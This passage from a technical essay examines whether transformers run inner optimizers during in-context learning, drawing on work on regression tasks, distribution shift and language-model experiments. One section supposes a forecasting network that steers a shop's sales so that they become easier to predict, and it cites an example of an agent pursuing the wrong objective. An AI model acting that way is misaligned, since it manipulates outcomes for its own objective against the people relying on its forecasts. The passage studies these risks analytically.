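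For a transformer, the prompts would serve as the option sets, and researchers can vary them freely. But a network with few layers stops before reaching the minimum, so its output is not an optimal decision for the loss it reduces. Chan and colleagues describe methods for imperfect decisions, which penalize departures from optimality instead of ruling them out. A more promising approach for transformers is to use the intermediate steps as well as the final output.

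Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer rewards from behaviour, have similarly observed a learner's successive policies and assumed that each one improves on the last. Suppose a learner chooses among three actions with rewards 3, 2 and 0, starts with equal probabilities, and multiplies each probability by exp(ηr) before rescaling them to sum to one. With η = 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The logarithms of the ratios between successive probabilities are 0.5 and 1, so the gap between the second and third rewards is twice the gap between the first and second. The final policy, which always takes the first action, would show only that this action is the best.

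Successive layers offer the same kind of information, but the inference depends on knowing the learner's rule. Rewards of 30, 20 and 0 with η = 0.05 would produce the same probabilities. In a transformer the rule is unknown, so researchers have to infer it together with the objective, which brings back the ambiguity between curvature and step size.

### Does every program optimize something?

The zero objective is an extreme case of a broader objection to claims about inner optimizers. Any program can be described as maximizing a function defined to be largest when the program does exactly what it does. Critics conclude that calling a program an optimizer is uninformative unless its objective can be replaced with another. On this view, a regression transformer only applies a fixed formula, which happens to be the gradient step for the squared error.

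A least-squares solver with a hard-coded formula also has a fixed objective, but numerical analysts would still call it an optimizer. The ability to change objectives also comes in degrees. A network might switch between three losses depending on the prompt, or an edit to one internal parameter might change the loss. The larger the edit, the more it resembles building a new circuit rather than giving an existing optimizer a new target, and no obvious threshold separates the two.

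I think the better answer to the charge of emptiness is that a good description predicts things that were not used to construct it.

The squared-error account predicts the intermediate values, the mistakes on new prompts, and the effect of changing an example. EAGLE, for instance, reproduced the networks' state after every layer. A function tailored to a program's behaviour can't predict anything until the program has run.

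Descriptions with many objectives are somewhat less powerful. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies linear attention networks on binary Markov chains, sequences of zeros and ones in which each state depends only on the one before. The network sees complete chains and has to predict the last state of another. The paper proves that, for weights of a certain form, the layers perform preconditioned gradient descent on two groups of objectives at once. One of these objectives is the squared error, but several others are linear functions, which have no minimum.

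Ding and colleagues then followed twelve such objectives through a trained ten-layer network. The early layers moved towards a good compromise between them, but beyond a certain depth all twelve rose together. Every mixture with positive weights then rises too, so the description no longer explains what the later layers achieve. They suggest that the restricted form of the weights may be responsible.

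Lutz and colleagues object to describing a trained transformer as running gradient descent on parameters. They argue that a transformer only turns data into other data, and that its training never refers to a hidden parameter vector. Their own task supports this view. The visible block A was an 18 × 18 matrix of rank 10, so without noise the equation B = WA leaves W undetermined in 8 of 18 dimensions, although the missing block D = WC is still unique. A researcher therefore can't infer from the task which W the network has found.

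For ordinary regression, the two views are easier to reconcile. A linear attention network's prediction is linear in the query, so its coefficients define a weight vector w, even if no activation stores it. The algebra of the layers is the same in both views. Under the data-to-data view, however, a successful description in terms of w does not imply that the network stores w or its loss anywhere.

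### Narrowing the candidates

Researchers can choose prompts on which the remaining candidate objectives lead to different answers. Noise in the examples helps distinguish the squared error from a penalized version of it. In a direction of curvature λ, ridge regression keeps a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the least-squares solution, where ρ grows with the penalty. If a network shrinks its answers more when the examples are noisier, plain least squares cannot fully explain its behavior.

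Gradient descent that stops early also shrinks its solution. Two steps of size 0.5 keep 75 percent of the solution at curvature 1, exactly as ridge regression does with ρ = 1/3. At curvature 0.5, the gradient steps keep 44 percent and ridge regression keeps 60 percent. Methods that agree on evenly spread data can therefore give different solutions on uneven data.

Prompts with fewer examples than dimensions reveal the preconditioner. For a single example with input (1, 2) and output 5, plain gradient descent from zero ends at the weight vector (1, 2). With a preconditioner that makes steps in the first coordinate four times as large, it ends at (2.5, 1.25). Both vectors fit the example perfectly, but for the query (1, 0) they predict 1 and 2.5. With enough independent examples, both methods would converge to the same answer.

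Changing the directions in which the data vary can resolve the ambiguity between the two losses in the table. The second loss has the Hessian diag(1, 4)H, where H is the Hessian of the first and diag(1, 4) is the diagonal matrix with those entries. For the prompt in the table, H was the identity, so the product was symmetric. Suppose the next prompt has the Hessian

H = (2 1; 1 2)

The product is then (2 1; 4 8), which is not symmetric, so it cannot be the Hessian of any loss. A single fixed correction therefore cannot work for both prompts. If the principal directions vary enough between prompts, the only fixed corrections that work for all of them are multiples of the identity, which just rescale the loss.

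Varying the prompt can still fail to identify the objective if the preconditioner also depends on the prompt. Gradient descent on L takes the same steps as gradient descent on ½‖∇L‖² with the preconditioner H⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of L, so no choice of prompts can distinguish the two descriptions. The only reason to prefer the first is that it is simpler.

Interventions test whether the network uses a quantity that a probe can read. In the example with the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the first layer left residuals of 1 and 2, and the second moved the prediction for the query 3 from 3 to 4.5. Suppose a researcher raises the second residual from 2 to 3 between the layers. Under the gradient account, the final prediction should be higher by 0.1 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6, which makes it 5.1. If it stays at 4.5, the network is not using that residual, however well a probe reads it. Repeating the edit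 with different sizes also tests the form of the loss, because the effect grows in proportion to the residual for the squared error but not for the absolute error.

A similar edit distinguishes TD learning from regression on immediate rewards. Changing the next state's features should change the prediction of a multi-layer TD network but not that of a network that regresses on immediate rewards. The single layers that Wang and colleagues trained would behave like the regression network.

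### A regression loss and a goal about the world

Even if these tests ruled out every regression loss but one, that loss would not be a goal about the world. It depends on the numbers in the prompt and the model fitted to them, and the examples the network has already received cannot be changed by its output. A goal about the world concerns what happens after the output, so pursuing it requires some model of the output's effects.

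A shop might order its stock according to a network's demand forecasts. If the network minimizes squared error on past sales, influencing future sales does not reduce its loss, because they do not appear in it. A network with the goal of reducing its future errors could also issue forecasts that make sales easier to predict, for example by causing the shop to sell out of the same amount of stock every week. Concerns about systems that seek power or resources as a means to their ends apply to objectives about future outcomes like this one.

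Policy evaluation lies closer to the boundary, because the rewards come from an environment. But the agent chooses actions by a fixed rule, so the network's value estimates do not affect what it does. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) shows that one linear attention layer can perform the updates of SARSA, a version of TD learning that estimates the value of actions, and of actor-critic methods, which also adjust the policy. A program outside the network uses the updated parameters to choose actions, and the resulting experience goes into the next prompt. On new tasks, the policies improved until their returns came close to the best achievable.

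In this arrangement, the network's outputs affect its later inputs, but Liang and Lai trained the layer to imitate the updates, and it applies the same formula to whatever experience the prompt contains. Only the whole loop, including the program that chooses the actions, increases the reward. To find a goal about the world inside a network, researchers would have to keep the examples fixed, change what the prompt implies about the consequences of an answer, and see whether the answer changes. A regression transformer cannot respond to such a change, because its prompts contain only inputs and outputs.

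## Behaviour outside the training distribution

An inner optimizer has to use the step sizes and preconditioner that outer training stored in the network's weights. A new prompt may differ from the training prompts in the function that produced its outputs, in the distribution of its inputs, or in its length. A looped network can also run for more iterations than it did in training. The table shows how each change affects gradient descent from zero weights on a noiseless linear problem when the step sizes and preconditioner stay unchanged.

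| Change | Effect on gradient descent with stored settings |
|---|---|
| Outputs ten times larger | The prediction also grows tenfold, so the relative error stays the same |
| Inputs more spread out | The steps may overshoot and diverge |
| More examples in the prompt | The error falls, but the stored step size is no longer the best one |
| More iterations | The error keeps falling, or keeps growing if the steps overshoot |

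A network that departs from this pattern is not running such a method, or is running it inaccurately.

### How depth amplifies a change in the inputs

Bordelon and colleagues derived a formula for failure under covariate shift, a change in the input distribution between training and use. Their network has L identical layers that leave the inputs unchanged. If all training prompts are very long and have input covariance S, every prompt's Hessian equals S, and the network can store the perfect preconditioner S⁻¹.

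Now the network receives a prompt whose inputs have covariance S′. The gradient is S′(w − w*), the network still multiplies it by S⁻¹, and each layer therefore multiplies the error w − w* by I − S⁻¹S′. After L layers, the initial error has been multiplied by

(I − S⁻¹S′)ᴸ

If S′ equals S, this is zero. If every variance is c times its training value, the matrix is simply 1 − c times the identity. The loss is then proportional to

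c(1 − c)²ᴸ

where the extra c appears because larger inputs make the same error in w more costly. The table gives the loss in units of what always predicting zero would cost on the training prompts.

| c | 1 layer | 2 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.000008 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 48 | 196,608 |

Let c be the ratio of the input variance to its value in training. At c = 1.5, each layer overshoots but still halves the error, so eight layers remove almost all of it. At c = 3, each layer overshoots so far that the error doubles, even though the inputs are only 73 percent larger than in training (variance grows with the square of size). Because every layer repeats the same step, extra layers reduce the error when c is below 2 and increase it when c is above 2.

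More generally, adding depth hurts performance if the variance in any direction is more than twice its training value, even if the total variance stays the same. If the training variances are 4 and 1, rotating the data by more than 28 degrees is enough to cause this. When Bordelon and colleagues rotated a covariance matrix by increasing amounts, the loss rose at every depth.

The factor of two assumes very long prompts. With two examples per dimension, random variation in the examples already brings the steepest direction close to the stability limit, and a 3 percent rise in variance pushes it past that limit. The error in that direction then grows only slowly, so a network with few layers would lose little accuracy.

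GD++ can fail more abruptly because it also uses its stored γ to change the inputs. If γλ is 3 for some eigenvalue λ of XXᵀ, the product grows to 12 after one layer and 1,452 after two.

### What varied training data buys

A network cannot store the right preconditioner if the covariance changes from prompt to prompt. Bordelon and colleagues trained on prompts whose covariances had the same eigenvalues but were randomly rotated. They proved that gradient flow from zero weights then keeps the preconditioner a multiple of the identity. The network therefore learns plain gradient descent with one step size, which works equally well for every rotation.

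However, the error falls more slowly with depth. With variances of 4 and 1 and very long prompts, the best single step leaves 11 percent of the squared error and eight layers leave about 0.01 percent, whereas the network trained on a fixed covariance removes all of it with one layer. If the variances follow a power law, the loss falls only as L^(−β), where β is larger when the low-variance directions matter less.

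The slower method handles changes in the direction of the variance better, but not changes in its size. In the example, its best step size for eight layers is 0.38, and at that step size it diverges along the steepest direction once all variances grow by 32 percent. The network with the stored preconditioner could tolerate growth of up to 100 percent, provided the directions stayed the same.

Varying the variances themselves during training does not rescue a single layer. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* shows that such a layer, trained on one covariance, answers a prompt with doubled inputs with four times the correct value. The paper then draws each variance independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that gradient flow still reaches the global minimum of the outer loss, but for very long prompts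 the layer's average prediction is only a third of the correct value. The fraction comes from the moments of the variance λ:

E[λ] E[λ²] / E[λ³] = 1 × 2 / 6

The step is too short for typical prompts for the same reason as in the sequence models that Zheng and colleagues analysed, where the factor was one fifth.

### Standard transformers on unfamiliar inputs

Larger networks perform better outside the training distribution. The same paper trained GPT-2-style transformers in 20 dimensions on prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples, with either equal variances or random ones drawn from an exponential distribution. It then tested them on random variances multiplied by 1, 4 or 9. Networks trained only on equal variances succeeded at a factor of 1 and failed at 4 and 9. Networks trained on random variances did better at the larger factors, but at 9 they still did worse than least squares.

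The networks succeed at a factor of 1, where about 95 percent of prompts have at least one of their 20 exponentially distributed variances above 2. That is the limit for a stored preconditioner on long prompts, so the networks seem to adjust to the prompt more than a fixed sequence of gradient steps could. The division in softmax or rewriting of the inputs might explain this, but the experiment does not show which.

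Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, also found that varying the covariance across training prompts improved performance under covariate shift. Working in eight dimensions, they drew each variance uniformly between 0 and 2 for every training prompt. They then tested on three kinds of data that did not match the training distribution, with variances that were all 4, variances that fell steeply from one coordinate to the next, or random rotations.

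A harsher test leaves some directions out of training. In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) used the setup of Garg and colleagues, with 20 dimensions and 40 examples, but confined the training inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace. They tested the transformer on inputs from that subspace, from the ten perpendicular directions, and from the whole space. Least squares solves all three cases given enough examples. The transformer worked only in the training subspace, and even there its error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares. Results were very similar when they confined the weight vectors instead of the inputs.

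Hill and colleagues conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent nor similar rules can explain how the transformer generalizes. The experiment does rule out exact least squares, but it is weaker evidence against an optimizer with a learned preconditioner, which could also fail the test if trained this way. If the training inputs never vary in ten directions, nothing in outer training favours a sensible step size there. If the weight vectors never have a component in those directions, the best predictor for the training prompts does not use them, and a preconditioner can produce the same result by setting the corresponding entries to zero.

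Hill and colleagues found that the network's activations just before the final readout tended to share the same top two singular vectors across familiar prompts, but not across unfamiliar ones. A measure of this pattern was highly correlated with low loss, so it might be used to detect prompts outside the range the network can handle.

### New functions

New functions should be easier to handle than other shifts from the training distribution. In gradient descent from zero, GD++ and least squares, the prediction for fixed inputs is a linear function of the example outputs. If such a method predicts correctly for a set of weight vectors that spans the whole space, it therefore predicts correctly for all weight vectors, including much larger ones.

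Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found that in-context learning in standard transformers depends on the training distribution. They trained a separate network, with 12 layers and eight heads per layer, on noiseless polynomials of each degree from 1 to 6. During training, they drew inputs and coefficients from the range −1 to 1. At test time, they kept the input range and drew coefficients from −σ to σ.

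The table gives the mean squared error for degree 1, where the function is a straight line a + bx. The last column is 4σ²/9, the expected squared output.

| σ | Standard network | Trained without final normalization | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.000004 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 5.11 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 35.98 | 44.4 |

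The error increases partly because the outputs are larger, but it also grows as a share of the squared output, from negligible to 61 percent. Least squares stays exact throughout. Kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel, another standard method, has an error of 0.0023 at σ = 10.

One cause is that the output saturates. Standard transformers normalize each token's vector before the final readout, which limits its length whatever the prompt contains. Naim and colleagues proved that the prediction therefore cannot exceed a fixed bound, and in their experiments predictions levelled off at fixed values as the inputs grew. Normalization inside the network doesn't impose such a bound by itself, because each layer adds its update to a vector that hasn't been normalized.

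The bound cannot be the whole explanation, since networks trained without the final normalization failed just as badly. A more direct test multiplied only the outputs in a prompt by a constant. The predictions of networks with and without the normalization grew much less than the outputs, while those of least squares and kernel ridge regression grew in proportion.

Naim and colleagues' other proposed cause is concentrated attention. If one token's score exceeds all others by Δ, softmax gives it a weight of at least

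1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

where n is the number of tokens. With 41 tokens and a gap of 5, that is 79 percent. They measured how many tokens the attention effectively uses as 1/Σaᵢ², where the aᵢ are the attention weights. When they drew the query from a range nine times as wide, this number fell to about 1.8 in the first layer.

This measurement shows that attention becomes concentrated, but the evidence that concentration causes the failure is weak. Flattening the attention weights in a trained network did not restore accuracy, and neither did training with flatter weights or with linear attention. The measurement also used larger queries, whereas the errors in the table come from larger coefficients.

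### How many training tasks, and how different

Whether a network learns a general method also depends on how many functions it sees in training. If those functions come from only a few weight vectors, the best strategy for the training prompts is to average the vectors that fit the examples. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul et al., 2023) reports a threshold in the number of training vectors. Transformers trained on fewer vectors than this behaved much like the averaging method and did poorly on new vectors. Those trained on more came close to ridge regression, even though averaging over the known vectors would have given a lower training loss.

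In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how different the training weight vectors were from one another. They drew these 10-dimensional vectors from a cap on the unit sphere, meaning all unit vectors within some angle of a fixed direction. They trained 10-layer transformers with 50 examples per prompt, using caps from 15 to 180 degrees, and tested them on vectors from narrow bands of the sphere.

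Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With caps of about 120 degrees or more, they did equally well everywhere, including close to the opposite pole. Noisy outputs raised this threshold to about 135 degrees. In ten dimensions, a 120-degree cap already covers 94 percent of the sphere, so the networks had little left to extrapolate to. But the threshold stayed near 120 degrees in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75 percent. It was also the same for networks with two, three and ten layers.

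Even a narrow cap spans all ten dimensions, so a linear method that solved every problem inside it would also solve every problem outside. The networks trained on narrow caps must therefore have used knowledge of where the training vectors lay. With short prompts, this knowledge helped them beat least squares inside the cap. The difference in span may also explain why Hill and colleagues saw no generalization, since their training vectors left ten directions unexplored.

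Goddard and colleagues then varied both kinds of diversity together in 480 networks, using 4 to 2,048 training vectors and caps of every size. Networks trained on few vectors spread over a wide cap failed even on new vectors inside it. With many vectors, networks trained on a narrow cap did well only inside it, while those trained on a wide cap did well everywhere. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context*, a theoretical analysis of linear attention, also finds a sharp transition in the error on new data, governed by the structure of the tasks.

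Task diversity also affects how transformers handle unfamiliar noise levels. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to predict both the output and its uncertainty, with a typical noise level of about 1, and tested them at 0.5, 2 and 4. On familiar noise, the transformers nearly matched the Bayesian predictor for the training distribution. At unfamiliar levels, the Bayesian predictor's initial assumptions were wrong, but additional examples corrected them. When the shift was large, the transformers' predictions differed from the Bayesian ones, though less after training on 65,536 tasks than on 4,096.

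### Longer prompts and more iterations

A single linear attention layer benefits from longer prompts only up to a point. With a step size of 40/61, which suits 40 examples in 20 dimensions, it returns only 40/61 of the correct answer even with unlimited examples and equal variances. About 12 percent of the squared error remains.

Standard transformers can fail outright on prompts longer than those used in training. In the covariance experiments, the error of the GPT-2-style networks spiked as soon as prompts exceeded the training length. The researchers suspected the positional encodings, vectors that indicate each token's place in the sequence, because training never updates the encodings for positions beyond that length.

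Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks on prompts of up to 44 examples and evaluating them on prompts of up to 100. Performance dropped sharply beyond 44 examples with the usual positional encodings, but the uncertainty estimates stayed close to the Bayesian ones when the networks had no encodings. Shifting the encodings by random amounts during training also helped, because the networks then saw the later encodings without seeing longer prompts. Removing the encodings was less effective for prompts shorter than those in training, and networks trained on 45 or more examples did worse on prompts with fewer than 20.

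The number of examples can also overstate how much data a prompt contains. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, analysed linear attention on prompts whose successive inputs resemble each other. If the query is independent of the examples, a prompt of ℓ correlated examples is worth

ℓ(1 + ρ)/(k + ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the noise variance and k measures the correlation, with k = 1 for independent inputs. If the correlation between two inputs decays as e^(−m/5) with their distance m, k is about 5. Without noise, 100 such examples are then worth about 20 independent ones. A query that is itself correlated with the examples lowers the error, and softmax attention benefits from this much more than linear attention.

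According to Bordelon and colleagues' formula, the effect of additional iterations depends on whether the variances fall or rise. If all variances fall to a tenth of their training values, 19 percent of the squared error remains after eight passes through the shared layer and 0.003 percent after fifty. If they triple, every additional pass multiplies the squared error by four. Extra passes can therefore correct steps that are too short but make overshooting worse. This may be why the looped networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained kept improving even on inputs with a different covariance.

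### Regression prompts for a sequence predictor

The best evidence of a general procedure comes from networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained to predict sequences from dynamical systems. These networks had never seen a regression prompt, yet they learned regression tasks from examples in the prompt, after a brief rise in error known as early ascent.

The rise comes from the spurious pairs described earlier, which join each output to the next, unrelated input. Such a pair acts like an example with a random answer. When there are few examples, fitting these random answers can make the prediction worse than predicting zero.

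More examples average out the randomness but do not remove the error completely. Suppose that y = Wx, where the inputs have equal variance in every direction and W preserves lengths. The spurious pairs then double the second-moment matrix of the fit's inputs without adding any consistent relationship between inputs and outputs. With unlimited examples, least squares on all the pairs gives W/2 instead of W, so a quarter of the squared error remains. This agrees with the finding that the networks' error falls less than it should. (Prompt tuning can partly repair this, as the section on steering explains.)

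Here the optimizer still works outside its training distribution but fits the wrong data. This is a harmless version of the failure in Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, where the agent navigates expertly to the wrong objects. In most of the other experiments, the networks lost the ability to optimize.

### No optimizer, or one with fixed settings?

A network that fails under distribution shift may still contain an optimizer. A single linear attention layer provably learns to take one gradient step, and its stored step size predicts exactly how it fails under covariate shift. Outer training also favours specialization. With a fixed number of layers, a preconditioner that suits the training prompts can beat a more general method, and the outer loss does not penalize poor performance on prompts that never occur in training. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with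 Sequence Models* (2025) describes it as unclear whether a model can learn a precise and general algorithm from data, even if it can express one.

Fixed settings cannot explain every failure, however. No stored step size or preconditioner makes gradient descent from zero lose accuracy, relative to the answer, when all the outputs grow, but the standard transformers that Naim and colleagues tested did lose accuracy in this way. The failure persisted when Naim and colleagues divided each prompt's outputs by their own scale and multiplied the prediction back afterwards. This rescaling should have solved the problem if the networks were approximating an optimizer whose internal multiplications are accurate only for numbers of the size seen in training.

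Linear attention networks probably contain optimizers with fixed settings, while many standard transformers probably contain procedures that match an optimizer only near their training data. The sequence predictors show that such a procedure can still solve a new kind of task.

Measuring the prediction after each layer could distinguish the two explanations better than measuring only the final error. If all the variances in a long prompt are 1.5 times their training values, a network with a stored preconditioner should overshoot the answer by half after one layer, undershoot it by a quarter after two, and overshoot it by an eighth after three. There is no reason to expect this sequence from a network that merely matches least squares on prompts like those in training.

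## Evidence from language models

Language models can also learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, even though they are not trained on regression prompts. In 2022 researchers proposed that a prompt works like fine-tuning, which is further training of the model's weights on examples of a single task. Later experiments have weakened this claim considerably, and for many language tasks other explanations now have better evidence.

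### The claim that GPT fine-tunes itself

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, started from the regrouped form of linear attention given earlier. For the query vector q, the layer's output is

(W₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

where W₀ is the matrix the layer would apply without any examples, and the sum runs over the tokens of the examples. A gradient step on an ordinary linear layer also adds a sum of such products to its weights, each made of an error and an input. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values vᵢ "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

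This rearrangement works for every linear attention layer, including one with random weights. In the construction for regression, the value matrix computes a prediction error, w₀·x − y. The general formula doesn't require the values to be errors, so the claim about GPT depends on experiments.

Those experiments used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification tasks. The team compared a prompt of up to 32 examples with fine-tuning on the same examples in the same order, one step per example. Fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices. The table gives averages over the six tasks.

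| Measure | 1.3B | 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that the prompt also corrected | 86% | 89% |
| Cosine similarity between the changes that the prompt and fine-tuning made to attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 |
| Cosine similarity between attention scores with the prompt and after fine-tuning | 0.442 | 0.434 |
| The same, but before fine-tuning | 0.338 | 0.355 |
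| Rank correlation between the attention paid to example tokens and a matching score for fine-tuning | 0.193 | 0.214 |

Random changes scored about zero on attention outputs and on rank correlation, but they are a weak baseline. Any two changes that improve a model on the same task will probably resemble each other more than either resembles a random change. A cosine similarity of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees. The high percentages in the first row are also weaker evidence than they look. On one sentiment task, the smaller model reached 92.7 percent accuracy with the prompt, so we would expect the prompt to cover about 92 percent of fine-tuning's corrections, as it did. Fine-tuning reached only 73.9 percent on that task, up from 70.5 percent with no examples.

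As further support, Dai and colleagues added a form of momentum, a moving average of past values that favours recent tokens, to the attention layers of a 350-million-parameter model. The model's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 51.9 to 54.7 percent. They note that favouring recent tokens is known to help language modelling, so the gain may be unrelated to gradient descent.

### Untrained models score as well

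In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) found a flaw in the similarity measure for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length one before subtracting the output without examples. If two unrelated random changes each double the length of an output, this scaling leaves part of the original output in both differences, and their similarity is 0.25, higher than either average in the table. Without the scaling, the average for the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

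They also applied the measures to a model with random weights, which cannot learn in context. Averaged over five tasks, its similarity for attention outputs was 0.088, compared with 0.086 for the trained model. For attention scores, they compared the changes instead of the raw scores. The trained model's similarity was higher on this measure, at 0.22 against 0.15, but most of the difference came from one task. Similarities of this size are therefore poor evidence that training has produced an optimizer.

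The structure of transformers also gives reason to doubt the claim. When a model reads a prompt, the change at each layer can depend only on the layers below it, whereas in fine-tuning the gradient for a layer also depends on all the layers above it. Deutch and colleagues designed a variant of gradient descent that removes the dependence on higher layers. It applies the model's final readout at each layer to predict the next token, then updates that layer with a gradient step on the loss of that prediction alone. Over six tasks, the similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. Deutch and colleagues acknowledge that these similarities are still low and that the increase might have irrelevant causes.

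These results are evidence against the idea that a language model computes gradients for its own weights. Language models might still fit a small model in their activations, as the regression networks do.

### Comparison with real gradient descent

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the outputs of in-context learning and gradient descent. They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples of each of four tasks, covering news topics, sentiment and two kinds of logical inference. They also fine-tuned copies of the model on the same examples for up to 200 passes. In some copies they updated all the weights, and in others only the value matrix of one layer, where they thought a smaller inner model might be located.

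Gradient descent on a whole set of examples averages their gradients, so their order makes no difference. In-context learning was sensitive to order in an experiment that used ten orders of eight news examples. LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied much more across these orders when the examples were in the prompt than when the model was fine-tuned on them, even with fine-tuning methods that process examples in small batches and so depend somewhat on order. Qwen-7B and GPT-J behaved similarly.

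The output distributions differed too. Shen and colleagues took the ten most probable next tokens under each method and counted how many were the same. A prompt and a fine-tuned model shared fewer of these tokens than two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data to reach accuracy comparable to that of prompts with only a few examples. Its accuracy on the four tasks was between 36 and 49 percent with 8 examples, and between 65 and 75 percent with 512.

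Together these results rule out an exact match between in-context learning and ordinary fine-tuning in these models. The effect of example order is weaker evidence against inner optimizers in general. Language models process text from left to right, so the tokens of an early example cannot use information from later ones, and an optimizer spread over these tokens could easily depend on their order. The order effect counts equally against one of the main rival explanations, exact Bayesian inference from independent examples, which doesn't depend on order.

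Shen and colleagues also object that, at LLaMA's size, the single-layer construction needs key and query matrices that are more than 99.99 percent zeros, whereas LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer. But the number of zeros depends on the coordinates. Rotating all the token vectors and adjusting the weights to match gives a linear attention layer that performs the same gradient step with hardly any zeros in its matrices.

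### A prompt as a change in weights

In 2025, researchers found an exact way to express a prompt as a change in weights. Let a be the attention layer's output for a query token without the prompt, and a_C its output with the prompt. W is the first weight matrix of the MLP that follows. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that removing the prompt and adding

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

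to W leaves the output the same. The reason is that aᵀa = ‖a‖², so (W + ΔW)a = Wa_C, and the rest of the MLP receives the same numbers as before. The matrix ΔW is a column times a row, so it has rank one. It is also the smallest matrix that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries. If the block has a residual connection, which adds the attention output to the MLP's output, a bias has to change as well.

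For example, suppose W is the identity and the prompt changes a from (1, 1) to (3, 1). In the block notation used earlier, ΔW is (1 1; 0 0), and adding it to W turns (1, 1) into (3, 1). For a different query with a = (1, −1), the same ΔW has no effect, even if the prompt would have changed a for that query too. So the change in weights has to be computed separately for each query.

The original theorem left out features of real language models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to every token position, to later blocks and to a common form of normalization, and tests it on a five-layer regression transformer. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covers the architectures of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and other model families. Many of these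 architectures have no biases, so another parameter has to absorb the rest of the prompt's effect. In Gemma, that parameter is a vector that scales the MLP's output.

Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They recomputed the weights for every new token and ran the changed model without the prompt. In 32-bit arithmetic, it chose the same token as the original model every time. In 16-bit arithmetic, it did so 87.5 percent of the time, and a numerically more stable version of the update raised this to 100 percent. The method also worked for a prompt containing an image and for a Falcon model.

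### Equal outputs do not identify a loss

If one adds the prompt's tokens one at a time, the equivalent weights change in steps. Dherin and colleagues showed that each step can be written as gradient descent, but they point out that this is true of any sequence of additions. If a step adds a matrix G to the weights, it is a gradient step of size h on the linear function

L(W) = −trace(GᵀW)/h

This loss function has no minimum, and a new function is needed for each token. The description applies equally to a network with random weights and to a prompt that makes the answer worse. Like the tailored functions discussed earlier, the loss can't be used to predict anything until the model has run. A loss function would be informative if it stayed the same from step to step and measured performance on the task, and if its value fell as examples arrived.

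Dherin and colleagues did find such a loss in regression. For linear attention with suitable weights, the implicit change is exactly one gradient step on the squared error. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning. They also fitted a single weight change to up to 100 queries, and it approximated the prompt's effect on new queries too. This suggests that the prompt's effect in that network is close to that of one fitted model. None of these tests used text. Goldwaser and colleagues, who used language models, caution that the equivalence doesn't show that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

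### Recognizing a known task

The examples in a prompt may only show the model which familiar task to perform, as in the French translation prompt at the start. The best evidence is that replacing correct labels with random ones often lowers accuracy only modestly on classification and multiple-choice tasks, as Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Context Sticks*. An optimizer would learn nothing useful by fitting random labels, so much of the benefit must come from elsewhere, such as the prompt's format and the set of possible answers. Task recognition would also explain why LLaMA-7B did about as well with a few examples in its prompt as after fine-tuning on 512, but it explains less about tasks whose rule the model has never encountered.

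Bayesian inference gives a more precise version of this idea. Shen and colleagues describe a proposal by Xie and others that a language model learns many hidden concepts during training, then infers which one the examples in a prompt share. This inference can require very few examples. Suppose a model assigns a task a prior probability of 1 percent, and each example is ten times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. After three examples, the odds are 10 to 0.99, so the task's probability is 91 percent. However, the closest numerical matches to Bayesian predictions come from small networks trained on regression, where the Bayesian answer can be identical to an optimizer's. A Bayesian account describes which answer a model should give, and an inner optimizer could be the mechanism that computes it.

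### Induction heads and function vectors

Two other explanations attribute in-context learning to particular attention heads. Induction heads, the copying circuits described earlier, were the leading candidate after *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). In small models, these heads appeared during training at about the time in-context learning improved, and removing them made in-context learning worse. The paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is different from accuracy on a task given by examples.

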